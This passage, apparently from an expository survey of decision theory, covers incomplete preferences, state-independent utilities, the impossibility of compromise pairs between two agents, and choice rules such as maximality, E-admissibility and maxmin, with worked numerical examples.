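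If preferences over acts are complete and satisfy independence and the Archimedean axiom, a linear function represents them. This function gives each outcome c a value v(s, c) in each state s, and scores an act by adding up these values, each multiplied by the chance that the act gives c in state s. Nothing yet makes middle worth as much in state 1 as in state 2, and sometimes an outcome's worth does depend on the state, as an umbrella's depends on the weather. The function comes from a probability-utility pair only if

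v(s, c) = p(s)·u(c),

where u assigns each outcome the same utility in every state. Such a utility function is state-independent. Anscombe and Aumann added an axiom to secure it. The agent must rank two lotteries in the same way whether it would receive them in every state or in only one, unless it treats that one state as impossible. For complete preferences, exactly one probability-utility pair then fits.

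Even so, the probability in that pair rests partly on a convention. Under the pair (0.2, 0.3), best contributes 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, and middle contributes 0.06 and 0.24. Another agent might think the states equally likely but value best at 0.4 in state 1 and 1.6 in state 2, and middle at 0.12 and 0.48. The contributions are the same, so the preferences are too. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the same preferences can be represented in this way with any probability that gives a positive chance to every state the agent does not treat as impossible. They therefore do not claim that the pairs in their theory reveal what an agent really believes. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". What follows keeps the usual convention that best is worth 1 and worst 0 in every state.

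### Where does a gap come from?

Suppose an agent values middle at exactly 0.5, but its probability for state 1 can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and it ranks two acts only when every probability in that range gives the same ranking. It can rank any two lotteries with known chances, but it cannot rank a bet on state 1 against the 50% lottery. Truman Bewley's model of Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty without known odds) has this form. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (Rudloff and Ulus, 2020) describes this model as the case in which the agent ranks all outcomes but is undecided about how likely the states are.

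Now suppose the agent gives state 1 a probability of exactly 0.5, and x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. This agent can rank any two acts that yield only best or worst, because each such act has a single score, but it cannot rank middle against the 50% lottery. Aumann, and Dubra and colleagues, studied this kind of incompleteness.

These two examples suggest that an agent has settled values if it can rank all lotteries with known chances, and settled beliefs if it can rank all acts that yield only the best or the worst outcome. In 2012 Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella axiomatised both special cases, the first with many probabilities and one utility function, and the second with one probability and many utility functions. In 2013 Galaabaatar and Karni gave a representation with many probabilities and many utility functions. Both papers assume finitely many states.

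An agent may fail both tests, and then it matters which beliefs go with which utility functions. One approach is to keep separate sets of probabilities and utility functions, and combine every member of one with every member of the other. Nau observes that this preserves the traditional separation between beliefs and values, and that it arises naturally when an analyst asks about the two independently, as analysts often do. But he finds no compelling axiomatic basis for it. The alternative is a set of pairs, each a probability and a utility function, which may leave out some combinations. Using a set of pairs can change the agent's preferences, but Rudloff and Ulus, who use separate sets to calculate buying and selling prices for financial claims, note that it would not change their main results.

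### Two agents and no compromise

Let agent 1 have the pair (0.2, 0.3) and agent 2 the pair (0.8, 0.7). So agent 1 thinks state 1 unlikely and values middle little, while agent 2 thinks state 1 likely and values middle highly. Offer them two acts:

- F yields middle in state 1 and a 12% chance of best in state 2, and otherwise worst.
- G yields a 72% chance of best in state 1, and otherwise worst.

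Agent 1 scores F at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.156 and G at 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144. Agent 2 scores F at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.584 and G at 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576, so both prefer F. A natural compromise is to average their positions on both questions, which gives the pair (0.5, 0.5). Under that pair F scores 0.31 and G scores 0.36, so the compromise reverses their shared preference.

Seidenfeld and colleagues open their paper with a theorem they first published in 1989. Suppose two agents differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but rank some two prizes in the same order. Then the only probability-utility pairs that agree with all their shared strict preferences are the agents' own two, so no compromise pair does.

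The reason is how linear functions over acts combine. With two states and three outcomes, three numbers determine such a function: the score p of a bet on state 1, the score x of getting the middle outcome for certain, and the score a of getting the middle outcome in state 1 and the worst in state 2. If the function comes from a probability-utility pair, then a = px. For agent 1, p, x and a are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.06, and for agent 2 they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.56.

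The uniqueness theorem in section 4 applies to anything one can mix, including acts. It implies that every function that respects the shared preferences is a weighted average of the agents' own two functions. (The theorem concerns weak preferences, but since both agents prefer best to worst, every weak preference they share is a limit of strict ones.) Put weight w on agent 1 and 1 − w on agent 2, and average p, x and a separately. The result satisfies

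a − px = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(x₁ − x₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two agents. Here the right-hand side is 0.24·w(1 − w), which is zero only if w is 0 or 1. So no true average of the two functions is a probability-utility pair. With more states and outcomes, one can apply the same equation to any state and any outcome on which the agents differ.

The equation a = px describes a saddle-shaped surface. The straight line between two points on this surface leaves it unless the points have the same p or x. If the agents shared their beliefs, every average of their utility functions would be an acceptable compromise. The same would be true of every average of their probabilities if they shared their values.

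Averaging the agents' expected utilities still keeps every shared preference. With equal weights, F scores 0.37 and G scores 0.36. But the averaged function has p = 0.5, x = 0.5 and a = 0.31, so middle is worth 0.31/0.5 = 0.62 in state 1 and (0.5 − 0.31)/0.5 = 0.38 in state 2. Neither agent thinks that the value of middle depends on the state, but in the average it does, because each agent's valuation counts for more in the state that the agent thinks likely. Agent 2 values middle highly and thinks state 1 likely, so middle is worth more there.

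Combining the agents' beliefs and values freely does not help either. Consider two more acts:

- J yields a 12% chance of best in state 1 and a 32% chance of best in state 2, and otherwise worst.
- K yields worst in state 1 and middle in state 2.

Both agents prefer J to K. The table scores all four acts under five pairs.

| Pair (p, x) | F | G | J | K | Shared preferences it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
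| (0.2, 0.3), agent 1 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.28 | 0.24 | None |
| (0.8, 0.7), agent 2 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.16 | 0.14 | None |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Both |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.264 | 0.576 | 0.16 | 0.06 | F over G |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.236 | 0.144 | 0.28 | 0.56 | J over K |

An agent who keeps separate sets, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and utilities 0.3 and 0.7, therefore cannot rank F against G or J against K. An agent who keeps only the first two pairs can rank both. Adding the pair (0.5, 0.5) to those two changes the agent's preferences, whereas in section 4, where only values were unsettled, adding the valuations between 0.3 and 0.7 to a set that already contained both changed no preference.

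The theorem depends on the weak Pareto condition, under which one act must rank above another if both agents strictly prefer it. The strong Pareto condition also requires this when one agent strictly prefers the act and the other is indifferent, and no pair satisfies it. Agent 1's pair fails because it ties middle with the 30% lottery, although agent 2 strictly prefers middle. Agent 2's pair fails because it ties middle with the 70% lottery, although agent 1 strictly prefers the lottery.

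The two agents both prefer F to G, but for different reasons. F is much worse than G in state 1 by agent 1's values, but agent 1 thinks that state unlikely. Agent 2 thinks state 1 likely but sees almost no difference there, since middle is worth 0.7 and the 72% lottery 0.72. Someone with agent 2's beliefs and agent 1's values would think F a serious mistake. This is a reason to doubt that the agreement should carry much weight in a compromise. Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 to restrict the Pareto condition, which would allow the set of pairs to be convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues rejected this because they wanted the strict preferences that two such agents share to be a special case of the preferences their theory describes. Someone who regards agreement for opposed reasons as a coincidence has grounds for preferring separate sets, though these leave more gaps.

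Letting utilities depend on the state does not remove the difficulty. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by the same three statisticians, shows that when two agents' utilities may vary with the state but remain identifiable, a compromise that respects their shared preferences exists only under very restrictive conditions.

### Extending the preferences one act at a time

A set of pairs can consist of two separate points, so Seidenfeld and colleagues could not obtain it from the separating hyperplane theorem, which needs convex sets. Instead, they adapted a method that Edward Szpilrajn used in 1930 to show that every partial order extends to a complete one.

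Their theory starts with strict preference and three axioms. The first is that strict preference is transitive and no act is strictly better than itself. The second is independence, and the third is the continuity axiom that replaced the Archimedean one in section 5. The theory allows countably many prizes and finitely many states, and each lottery may involve infinitely many prizes.

Because strict preference is the starting point, indifference must be defined in a way that distinguishes it from the absence of a ranking. Two acts are indifferent when replacing one with the other in any mixture never changes which acts are unranked relative to that mixture.

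The construction then goes as follows.

1. If the agent has no worst and best act, add two new prizes for the purpose. Theorem 2 shows that one can always do this without changing any existing preference or violating the axioms.
2. Choose an act. Find the highest chance of best, against worst, that the agent ranks below the act and the lowest chance that it ranks above it. (More exactly, these are limits, which one takes along sequences of acts.) The numbers between these two bounds are the act's possible utilities, and the bounds themselves may or may not qualify.
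3. Pick one of the possible utilities, and add the judgement that the act is indifferent to the lottery with that chance of best, together with everything that follows from it. The enlarged preferences still satisfy the axioms.
4. Repeat this with another act, following a list chosen so that the utilities of the listed acts settle those of all the others.

At the end, the preferences are complete and a single linear function represents them. By Theorem 3, this always succeeds, at least for simple acts, meaning those with finitely many prizes.

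The procedure can settle every gap in the shared preferences of the two agents above without contradicting any of those preferences, yet arrive at a function with no state-independent utility. Both agents rank lotteries with less than a 20% chance of best below a bet on state 1, and those with more than an 80% chance above it, so the bet's possible utilities run from 0.2 to 0.8. If we pick 0.5, every other utility is fixed, because only the equal-weight average of the agents' functions gives the bet that utility. Middle then gets 0.5, and the act that yields middle in state 1 and worst in state 2 gets 0.31, where a probability-utility pair would give it 0.25. If we pick 0.2 instead, we arrive at agent 1's function.

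By Theorem 5, the procedure can produce exactly the bounded linear functions that agree with the agent's strict preferences over simple acts. There is always at least one such function, and together they form a convex set that does not depend on the order in which one takes the acts. Theorem 4 is the converse. It starts with any set of linear functions that all give worst 0, best 1 and every other act a score in between. If one act is strictly better than another exactly when every function scores it strictly higher, the resulting preferences satisfy all three axioms. As in section 4, different sets can give the same preferences, so Seidenfeld and colleagues use the largest.

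The restriction to simple acts matters when a lottery can involve infinitely many prizes r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Suppose the jth function in a set gives prize r₂ⱼ a utility of 0.5 and every other prize 0.25. One act yields the odd-numbered prizes with chances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and another does the same with the even-numbered prizes. Every function scores the first act at 0.25 and the second higher, so the second is strictly better. But the procedure can set the utility of r₁ to 0.25, then that of r₂, then that of r₃, because each choice is compatible with every function that gives a later prize 0.5. After infinitely many steps, all the prizes are worth 0.25 and the two acts tie. This cannot happen if some countable list of preferences implies all the others.

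Theorem 5 yields a convex set, which a hyperplane argument would also have given. Seidenfeld and colleagues defend their step-by-step method on the grounds that the hyperplane arguments known to them need assumptions about the boundary of the preferences. Some require every strict preference to survive small changes, and others start from weak preference, which does not show whether a preference at the boundary is strict. The step-by-step method needs neither. It also shows which values are still available at each step, which is useful when the functions must come from probability-utility pairs.

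### Almost state-independent utilities

The three axioms allow the value of middle to depend on the state. Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt Anscombe and Aumann's extra axiom to restrict this, but they first have to deal with states that the agent may or may not think possible.

Suppose an agent's probability for state 1 can be anything from 0.5 to 1 inclusive. The agent does not strictly prefer a bet on state 2 to getting worst for certain, because the two have equal expected utility if state 2 has probability 0. It is not indifferent between them either, because swapping one for the other can change a preference. A coin toss between a bet on state 1 and a bet on state 2 is equivalent to the 50% lottery, which the agent prefers to the 30% lottery. If worst replaces the bet on state 2, the toss has an expected utility between 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent no longer prefers it to the 30% lottery.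 Seidenfeld and colleagues call a state potentially null when, as with state 2 here, the agent has no strict preference between any two acts that differ only in that state.

Their fourth axiom excludes such states. For any other state, the agent must strictly prefer one lottery to another exactly when it strictly prefers an act that yields the first lottery in that state to an act that yields the second there and is otherwise the same. An axiom of this kind was enough to guarantee a probability-utility pair for complete preferences, but a counterexample in the 1995 paper shows that it is not enough for incomplete ones.

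The counterexample starts with two agents whose probability-utility pairs are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4). By the theorem on compromises, these are the only pairs that agree with the agents' shared strict preferences. The counterexample then adds two strict preferences, one for middle over the 10% lottery and one for the 40% lottery over middle. The first agent values middle at exactly 0.1 and the second at exactly 0.4, so each new preference rules out one of the pairs. No probability-utility pair agrees with the enlarged preferences, but they still satisfy all four axioms.

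In a 2003 conference version of his paper, Nau pictures the example as a line segment without its two end points. The segment contains the averages of the two agents' functions, and the missing end points were its only probability-utility pairs. From the first agent's end to the second's, the value of middle in state 1, its value in state 2 and its overall value all rise through every number strictly between 0.1 and 0.4. Rankings of lotteries are therefore the same in state 1, in state 2 and overall, which is all that the fourth axiom demands. But at each point on the segment, the values in the two states differ. Halfway along, they are 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.231 in state 2. The axiom can compare only the ranges of values that a set of functions allows, whereas a probability-utility pair requires the values to match within a single function. When preferences are complete, there is only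 one function, so the two requirements are the same.

Close to the missing end points, the values almost match. With 99% of the weight on the first agent, middle is worth about 0.109 in state 1 and 0.102 in state 2. With 99.9%, the two values differ by less than 0.001. The utilities are therefore almost state-independent, in the following sense. For any finite list of prizes and any positive number ε, however small, some function that agrees with the agent's strict preferences over simple acts has these two properties:

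- a set of states with probability at least 1 − ε exists on which the function's utility for each listed prize varies by at most ε;
- outside that set, the utilities may differ by more, but the agent gives those states a combined probability of at most ε.

A fifth axiom extends this to potentially null states, which the fourth axiom doesn't cover. Take two lotteries L and M, any state s, and any chance p from the sequence ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The first act yields L in s, and in every other state yields L with chance p and the worst outcome otherwise. The second act is the same but with M in place of L. The fifth axiom requires that the agent strictly prefers L to M if and only if they strictly prefer the first act to the second for every s and p. Because p is positive, the preference between the acts can stay strict even if s has zero probability. As p approaches zero, the acts come to differ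 only in s, so a function that agrees with the agent cannot reverse the ranking of L and M there.

Theorem 6 states that preferences satisfying all five axioms admit almost state-independent utilities. They admit fully state-independent utilities if, for each prize on a finite list, at least one end of its range of possible utilities is available when the procedure reaches that prize. In the counterexample, the two added preferences had removed both ends of the range for middle.

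### At least one pair, or only pairs?

Nau works with weak preferences that are preserved under limits, and with finitely many states and outcomes. His sets of functions include their boundaries, so the segment now includes the end points it was missing. He shows that preferences satisfy the axioms other than completeness and state-independence exactly when a closed convex set of state-dependent functions represents them. Adding an axiom like Anscombe and Aumann's also requires the set to contain at least one probability-utility pair.

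One pair is only a weak restriction, because the other functions in the set may still let the value of middle depend on the state. Consider an agent who is sure that the two states are equally likely, and whose value for middle can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each state, independently of its value in the other. The overall value of middle is the average of the two, so it also ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Because all the ranges match, the agent satisfies Nau's state-independence axiom. If strict preference is defined as agreement among all the functions, the agent also satisfies all five axioms of the 1995 theory.

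One act yields middle in state 1 and worst in state 2, and another yields worst in state 1 and middle in state 2. Any agent who thinks the states equally likely, and for whom the value of middle does not depend on the state, must be indifferent between these acts. This agent cannot rank them, even if the first act also gives a 10% chance of best in state 2. Middle might be worth 0.3 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2, in which case the first act scores 0.2 and the second 0.35. The pairs in the agent's set all give middle the same value in both states, so they imply preferences that the agent does not have.

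In this respect the axioms give only the one-way agreement that Aumann's utility gave for lotteries. Some pairs respect the agent's preferences, but the agent may still be unable to compare acts that all those pairs rank the same way. Nau obtains agreement in both directions by strengthening the state-independence axiom. The pairs are then the members of the convex set that have state-independent utilities, which are the points where the set meets the saddle-shaped surface. The strengthened theory would require the agent just described to be indifferent between the two acts. Duarte needs a similar strengthening in the quantum version, where a condition on the preferences alone turned out to be weaker than a condition on each representing function.

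Whether the stronger axiom is reasonable depends on why the agent's preferences have gaps. If the gaps arise because the agent hasn't settled how much middle is worth, the answer should be the same in both states, so the indifference seems right. If the agent has never considered the two situations together, the axiom attributes to the agent a judgement it hasn't made.

### Learning and Bayes' rule

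Beliefs change when an agent learns something, so a theory of unsettled beliefs has to explain how the set changes. Seidenfeld and colleagues define preferences conditional on an event by comparing acts that differ only if the event occurs. Independence guarantees that the comparison does not depend on what both acts yield if the event does not occur.

Their Theorem 8 then recovers Bayes' rule for each function in the set. If a probability and its utilities are in the set that represents the agent's preferences, then the probability updated on the event, with the same utilities, is in the set that represents the conditional preferences. The converse holds if the event is not potentially null and the updated function does not depend on a boundary value that the agent's strict preferences exclude. The agent who gives state 1 a probability between 0.5 and 1 illustrates the exception. Conditional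 on state 2, it has no strict preferences, not even for best over worst.

An example from the paper shows how beliefs and values constrain each other in this framework. There are three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and middle has the same utility x in each of them. The agent reports, among other things, that the following acts get steadily better:

1. a bet on state 1
2. middle in state 3 and worst otherwise
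3. a bet on state 2
4. a bet on state 3
5. middle for certain

In terms of pairs, this means

p₁ < p₃x < p₂ < p₃ < x.

Since p₁, p₂ and p₃ increase and add up to 1, p₃ is more than a third, and so is x, which is greater than p₃. The agent must therefore prefer middle to the lottery with a one-third chance of best. It must also prefer middle to the 40% lottery. The three probabilities add up to less than p₃x + p₃ + p₃, so 1 < p₃(2 + x) < x(2 + x), which means x > √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The agent's beliefs about the states therefore set a lower bound on the value of middle, even though the agent has only ranked acts and has not said what chance of best it considers equal to middle.

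Suppose the agent now learns that state 3 has not occurred, and let q be the updated probability of state 1. The updated set contains a pair with x = 0.415 and q = 0.293, and another with x = 0.455 and q = 0.379, but not their midpoint, x = 0.435 and q = 0.336. Since p₁ < p₃x and p₃ < x, the updated probability q = p₁/(1 − p₃) must be less than x²/(1 − x), which is about 0.335 at x = 0.435. Here too, averaging the agent's beliefs and values separately can produce a pair that does not respect its preferences, even though both original pairs do.

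## Does the representation say what to choose?

The theorems so far are about pairs of options, but many decisions involve more than two. If one option on a menu is at least as good as all the others, the agent can take it. An agent with incomplete preferences may face a menu without such an option, and then it needs a rule, in addition to its preferences, for which options it may choose.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

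Maximality permits an option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option to it. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed in the 1970s, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set. (The E stands for expectation.)

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, defines E-admissibility and maximality for sets of probabilities. An option is E-admissible if, under some member of the set, it scores at least as high as every alternative. It is maximal if, for each alternative, it scores at least as high as that alternative under some member. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may need a different member for each alternative. The rules coincide if the set has only one member or the menu has only two options. De Bock counts an option as strictly better only if it scores higher under every member. The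 other definition, from section 3, complicates the comparison in boundary cases, as shown below.

With three options they can disagree. Menu 1 offers the agent whose x runs from 0.3 to 0.7 the following lotteries.

| Option | Score | x = 0.3 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: middle for certain | x | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B: 50% best, 50% worst | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: 50% middle, 20% best, 30% worst | 0.5x + 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

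C scores higher than A when x is below 0.4, and higher than B when x is above 0.6. The agent therefore prefers neither A nor B to C, and maximality permits all three. But for every x, at least one of A and B scores at least 0.05 higher than C, so E-admissibility permits only A and B.

The argument for excluding C is that the agent is committed to the view that at least one of A and B is better than C, even though it can't tell which. De Bock's theory treats such judgements as basic. An agent can judge that a set contains at least one desirable option without identifying it. Maximality doesn't use these judgements because it compares C with one alternative at a time.

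One defence of C is that turning it down means taking A or B, and the agent prefers neither to C. The claim that either A or B must be better than C is also easier to understand for beliefs than for values. De Bock describes the probabilities in a set as candidates for a true but unknown one, but an agent who hasn't settled how much middle is worth need not think there is a true x to find out.

Evren gives an everyday version of the menu, based on an example by Klaus Nehring. An academic has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker whose tastes he doesn't know. One restaurant specialises in vegetarian food, another in meat, and a third serves both at a lower quality. He can't rank any two of them. But if the third is bad enough, it is never the best choice, whatever the speaker likes.

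### What a coin toss changes

Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. The toss scores 0.5x + 0.25, which is 0.05 more than C for every x. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to C, and C is no longer maximal. The same is true of any coin that selects A with a probability between 25% and 75%.

This is an instance of a general result about convex menus, which contain every mixture of their options. To see why, we can plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its scores at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. A is at (0.3, 0.7) and B at (0.5, 0.5), and their mixtures fill the straight line between them, on which the two coordinates add up to 1. C is at (0.35, 0.55), below the line.

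A convex menu forms a convex region in this plot. An option p is maximal if the region contains no point that is both higher than p and further to the right. If p is maximal, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a line through p with the region on one side and all the points above and to the right of p on the other. The slope of the line gives two nonnegative weights under which p has the highest weighted sum of the two scores on the menu. Any such weighted sum of the functions at 0.3 and 0.7 is, after rescaling, the function for some x from 0.3 to 0.7, so p is the best option for that x.

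Suppose one option is strictly preferred to another only when it scores higher under every function in the set. Evren proves that, if the set is compact, an option on a convex menu is maximal exactly when it is best for some function in the set's closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures of the functions and their limits. If the set is already convex and closed, E-admissibility therefore permits exactly those options on a menu that would still be maximal if the agent could also choose mixtures of the options.

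Flipping a coin is easy, so this looks like a strong argument for E-admissibility. But once the coin lands, the agent has either A or B, and it doesn't prefer either one to C. Whether this weakens the argument depends on how an agent should make choices in sequence (section 8).

### Options at the boundary

Under Dubra and colleagues' definition of strict preference, E-admissibility may permit an option that the agent likes strictly less than another available option. For example, it permits the 30% lottery even when middle is available, because of the tie at x = 0.3 described in section 2.

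Dropping the end points, which section 4 showed to be harmless for the preferences, solves this problem but can create another. Suppose the menu's region in the plot has a vertical right-hand edge that runs up to a point p and then curves smoothly away to the left. Nothing on the menu matches p at x = 0.3 and beats it at x = 0.7, so p is maximal. But only the function with x = 0.3 ranks p highest, and it ties p with the strictly worse options below it on the edge. E-admissibility therefore permits those worse options if the end points are kept and excludes p if they are dropped. Evren uses a similar example, and credits Aumann with showing that this difficulty never arises on a menu of finitely many options and their mixtures, where every maximal option is best for some Aumann utility.

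At the boundary, a small change in the menu can also remove a permitted option. When the only alternative is middle, the agent may choose the 31%, 30.1% or 30.01% lottery, but not the 30% lottery. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a shopper who may spend all her money on one good if the other costs even slightly more, but not if the prices are equal. They prove that limits of maximal options remain maximal on convex menus if the preferences satisfy a condition they call midpoint continuity. It requires that whenever y is strictly better than x, some point between x and y, or y itself, remains strictly better than x after any small enough change to that point and to x. The running agent violates this condition because any step from the 30% lottery towards middle lies on the edge of its preference cone.

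### Same preferences, different choices

Menu 2 replaces C with E, which gives middle with probability 0.5, best with probability 0.27 and worst with probability 0.23. E's score is 0.5x + 0.27. E scores at least as high as A when x is at most 0.54, and at least as high as B when x is at least 0.46. So E has the highest score for every x from 0.46 to 0.54.

If the agent's set is the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7, E-admissibility permits all three options. If the set contains only the two end points, E-admissibility permits only A and B. B is best at x = 0.3, where it scores 0.5 and E scores 0.42, and A is best at x = 0.7, where it scores 0.7 and E scores 0.62. The interval and the pair represent the same preferences, as section 4 showed, so an agent's preferences don't determine which options are E-admissible. Maximality depends only on the preferences, and it permits E in both cases.

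Allowing mixtures doesn't exclude E. E is at (0.42, 0.62) in the plot, above the line from A to B, so no mixture of A and B beats it at both end points.

Menus like this can identify the members of a set one at a time. If a coin toss between A and B replaces E, the toss is best only when x is 0.5 and all three options tie. E-admissibility therefore permits the toss if and only if 0.5 is in the set. Using the 40% lottery in place of B tests for 0.4 instead, and any other value can be tested the same way.

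*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2010) contains a general theorem of this kind for sets of probabilities. For any probability over finitely many states, the three statisticians construct a finite menu on which every option is E-admissible if and only if that probability is in the set. For example, to test whether an agent's set includes a probability of 0.2 for state 1 when there are two states, offer these acts:

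- the 20% lottery in both states
- a bet on state 1
- a 25% chance of best in state 2, and otherwise worst

All three acts have an expected utility of 0.2 when the probability of state 1 is 0.2. If the probability is higher, the bet is better than the lottery, and if it is lower, the last act is better than the lottery. The lottery is therefore E-admissible only if the set of probabilities for state 1 includes 0.2. Any two different sets of probabilities, convex or not, give different choices from at least one menu.

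Even two convex sets that differ by a single point can lead to different choices. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) consider the probabilities for three states in which p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, except the points where p₂ equals 2p₁ and p₁ is 0.2 or less. One act yields a utility of 0.2 in every state, another yields 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, and a third yields −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. The third act is best only at the missing points, so it isn't E-admissible. Adding the single point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes it E-admissible without changing any pairwise preference. Maximality allows the act in both cases, even if mixtures are available.

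### Should the set be convex?

Someone who knows only an agent's preferences can't tell whether its set is the interval or the pair. One solution is to use a set that the preferences determine. The set of all Aumann utilities works better than the largest representing set, which contains the constant functions. All options tie for best under a constant function, so E-admissibility with the largest set would permit everything. For the agent in the running example, the set of Aumann utilities contains every x strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, and E-admissibility with this set permits E.

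This choice assumes that an agent who accepts two valuations also accepts every valuation in between. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example to show that the corresponding assumption about beliefs can be wrong. Treatment T1 has a utility of 1 if a patient has no allergy and 0 if the patient does, and T2 has the reverse. T3 uses T1 if the weather is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny, but lowers the utility by 0.01. One expert puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent.

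| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose T3, which amounts to paying for irrelevant information. But T3 is best under the average of their probabilities, because the allergy and the weather are correlated in the average. Averaging created a similar artefact in section 6, where the value of middle came to depend on the state. A convex set that contains both experts' probabilities must also contain their average, so it permits T3. The set containing only the two experts' probabilities rules T3 out.

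The example is less decisive than it looks, because both experts prefer T3 to a coin toss between T1 and T2, which scores 0.5 with each of them. T3 selects the treatment according to the weather. Expert 1 expects clouds and favours T1, expert 2 expects sunshine and favours T2, and each gives T3 an 80% chance of selecting the treatment he or she favours. An agent who excluded T3 and then tossed a fair coin between T1 and T2 would be following a plan that both experts rank below T3. The same problem arises in Menu 2, where E beats a coin toss between A and B by 0.02 for every x, so an agent with only the two end points in its set should avoid choosing between A and B by tossing a coin.

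### Axioms for choices

Since pairwise preferences leave these questions open, one can start instead from a choice function, which specifies the options the agent finds acceptable in every menu. Seidenfeld and colleagues call a choice function coherent if, for some fixed set of probability-utility pairs, the acceptable options are exactly those with the highest expected utility under at least one pair. This is E-admissibility as defined above, except that Levi required the probabilities and the utilities to form convex sets. Seidenfeld and colleagues find an early version of the rule in *Foundations of Statistics*, where Savage calls an option that is never best "superfluous".

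Their axioms adapt Anscombe and Aumann's to menus, and the first two concern adding and removing options.

- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable.
- Removing rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable.

These two axioms allow whole menus to be compared. One menu ranks below another if the agent would reject everything in the first when offered both together. In Menu 1, the menu containing only C ranks below the menu containing A and B, but not below the menu containing only A or the one containing only B. Pairwise preferences cannot express this judgement.

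The remaining axioms require this comparison of menus to satisfy independence and continuity, and impose a dominance condition for acts that give at least as high a chance of the best outcome in every state. Another axiom requires the agent to reject an option from a menu if it would reject that option when all mixtures were also available. Maximality violates this axiom because it accepts C in Menu 1 but rejects C when the agent can toss a coin.

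Every coherent choice function satisfies the axioms. Conversely, if there are at least three prizes, any choice function that satisfies the axioms can be represented by a set of probabilities paired with almost state-independent utilities, the weakened kind described in section 6. The converse concerns agents with unsettled beliefs but settled values. De Bock later gave separate necessary and sufficient conditions for E-admissibility and for maximality with sets of probabilities.

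*Justifiable choice* (Heller 2012) obtains a similar result for unsettled values by weakening a standard axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that options x and y are both on two menus, and the agent is willing to choose x from the first menu and y from the second. The axiom implies that it is also willing to choose x from the second menu. The agent in the running example violates this axiom. It is willing to choose either middle or the 50% lottery when these are the only options. If we add the 55% lottery, it is still willing to choose middle but no longer willing to choose the 50% lottery.

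Heller's weaker axiom requires an agent to be willing to choose any option that is not revealed inferior to some mixture of the options on the menu. One option is revealed inferior to another if the agent never chooses the first when the second is on the menu or is a mixture of options on it. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this gives a unique convex set of utility functions, and the agent is willing to choose an option exactly when it is best according to at least one of them. On Heller's reading, each function is a justification the agent could give, and irrelevant features of the situation determine which one the agent uses.

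### Two relations instead of one

Rules that permit several options still leave the agent to pick one. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) give the agent two preference relations. The first contains the preferences the agent could convince others are right, and it may be incomplete. The second contains the preferences nobody could convince the agent are wrong, and it is complete because the agent must eventually decide. They compare the first to criminal law, where a court acquits by default unless guilt is proven, and the second to civil law, where a court has no obvious default and must rule for one side.

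The incomplete relation satisfies independence and ranks one act at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in a set. The complete relation satisfies independence only for mixtures with constant acts, which yield the same lottery in every state. Two axioms connect the relations.

- Consistency: if f is at least as good as g in the incomplete relation, it is also at least as good in the complete one.
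- Caution: if the incomplete relation doesn't rank an act at least as high as some constant act, then the constant act is at least as good in the complete relation.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given the other axioms, these two axioms hold exactly when the same closed convex set of probabilities represents both relations. The complete relation ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set, a rule known as maxmin.

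The agent in section 6, whose probability for state 1 runs from 0.2 to 0.8, can't rank a bet on state 1 against the 30% lottery. If it has to choose, it takes the lottery, because the bet's lowest score is 0.2. It is indifferent between a bet on state 1 and a bet on state 2, but it strictly prefers a coin toss between them, which scores 0.5 whatever the probability. Full independence would rule out that strict preference. Gilboa and colleagues reply that the indifference was only a default, adopted for lack of information, and that an agent need not base further preferences on it.

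This agent chooses the 40% lottery from a menu that also contains the two bets. The lottery is not E-admissible, because one of the bets scores at least 0.5 for any probability of state 1. Schervish and colleagues use a menu with the same structure to show how the three rules differ. Maximality permits all three options, E-admissibility permits only the bets, and maxmin selects only the lottery. If the agent can also toss a coin between the bets, maxmin selects the toss, which is best when the states are equally likely. Consistency doesn't rule out choosing the lottery, because it applies only to comparisons between two options.

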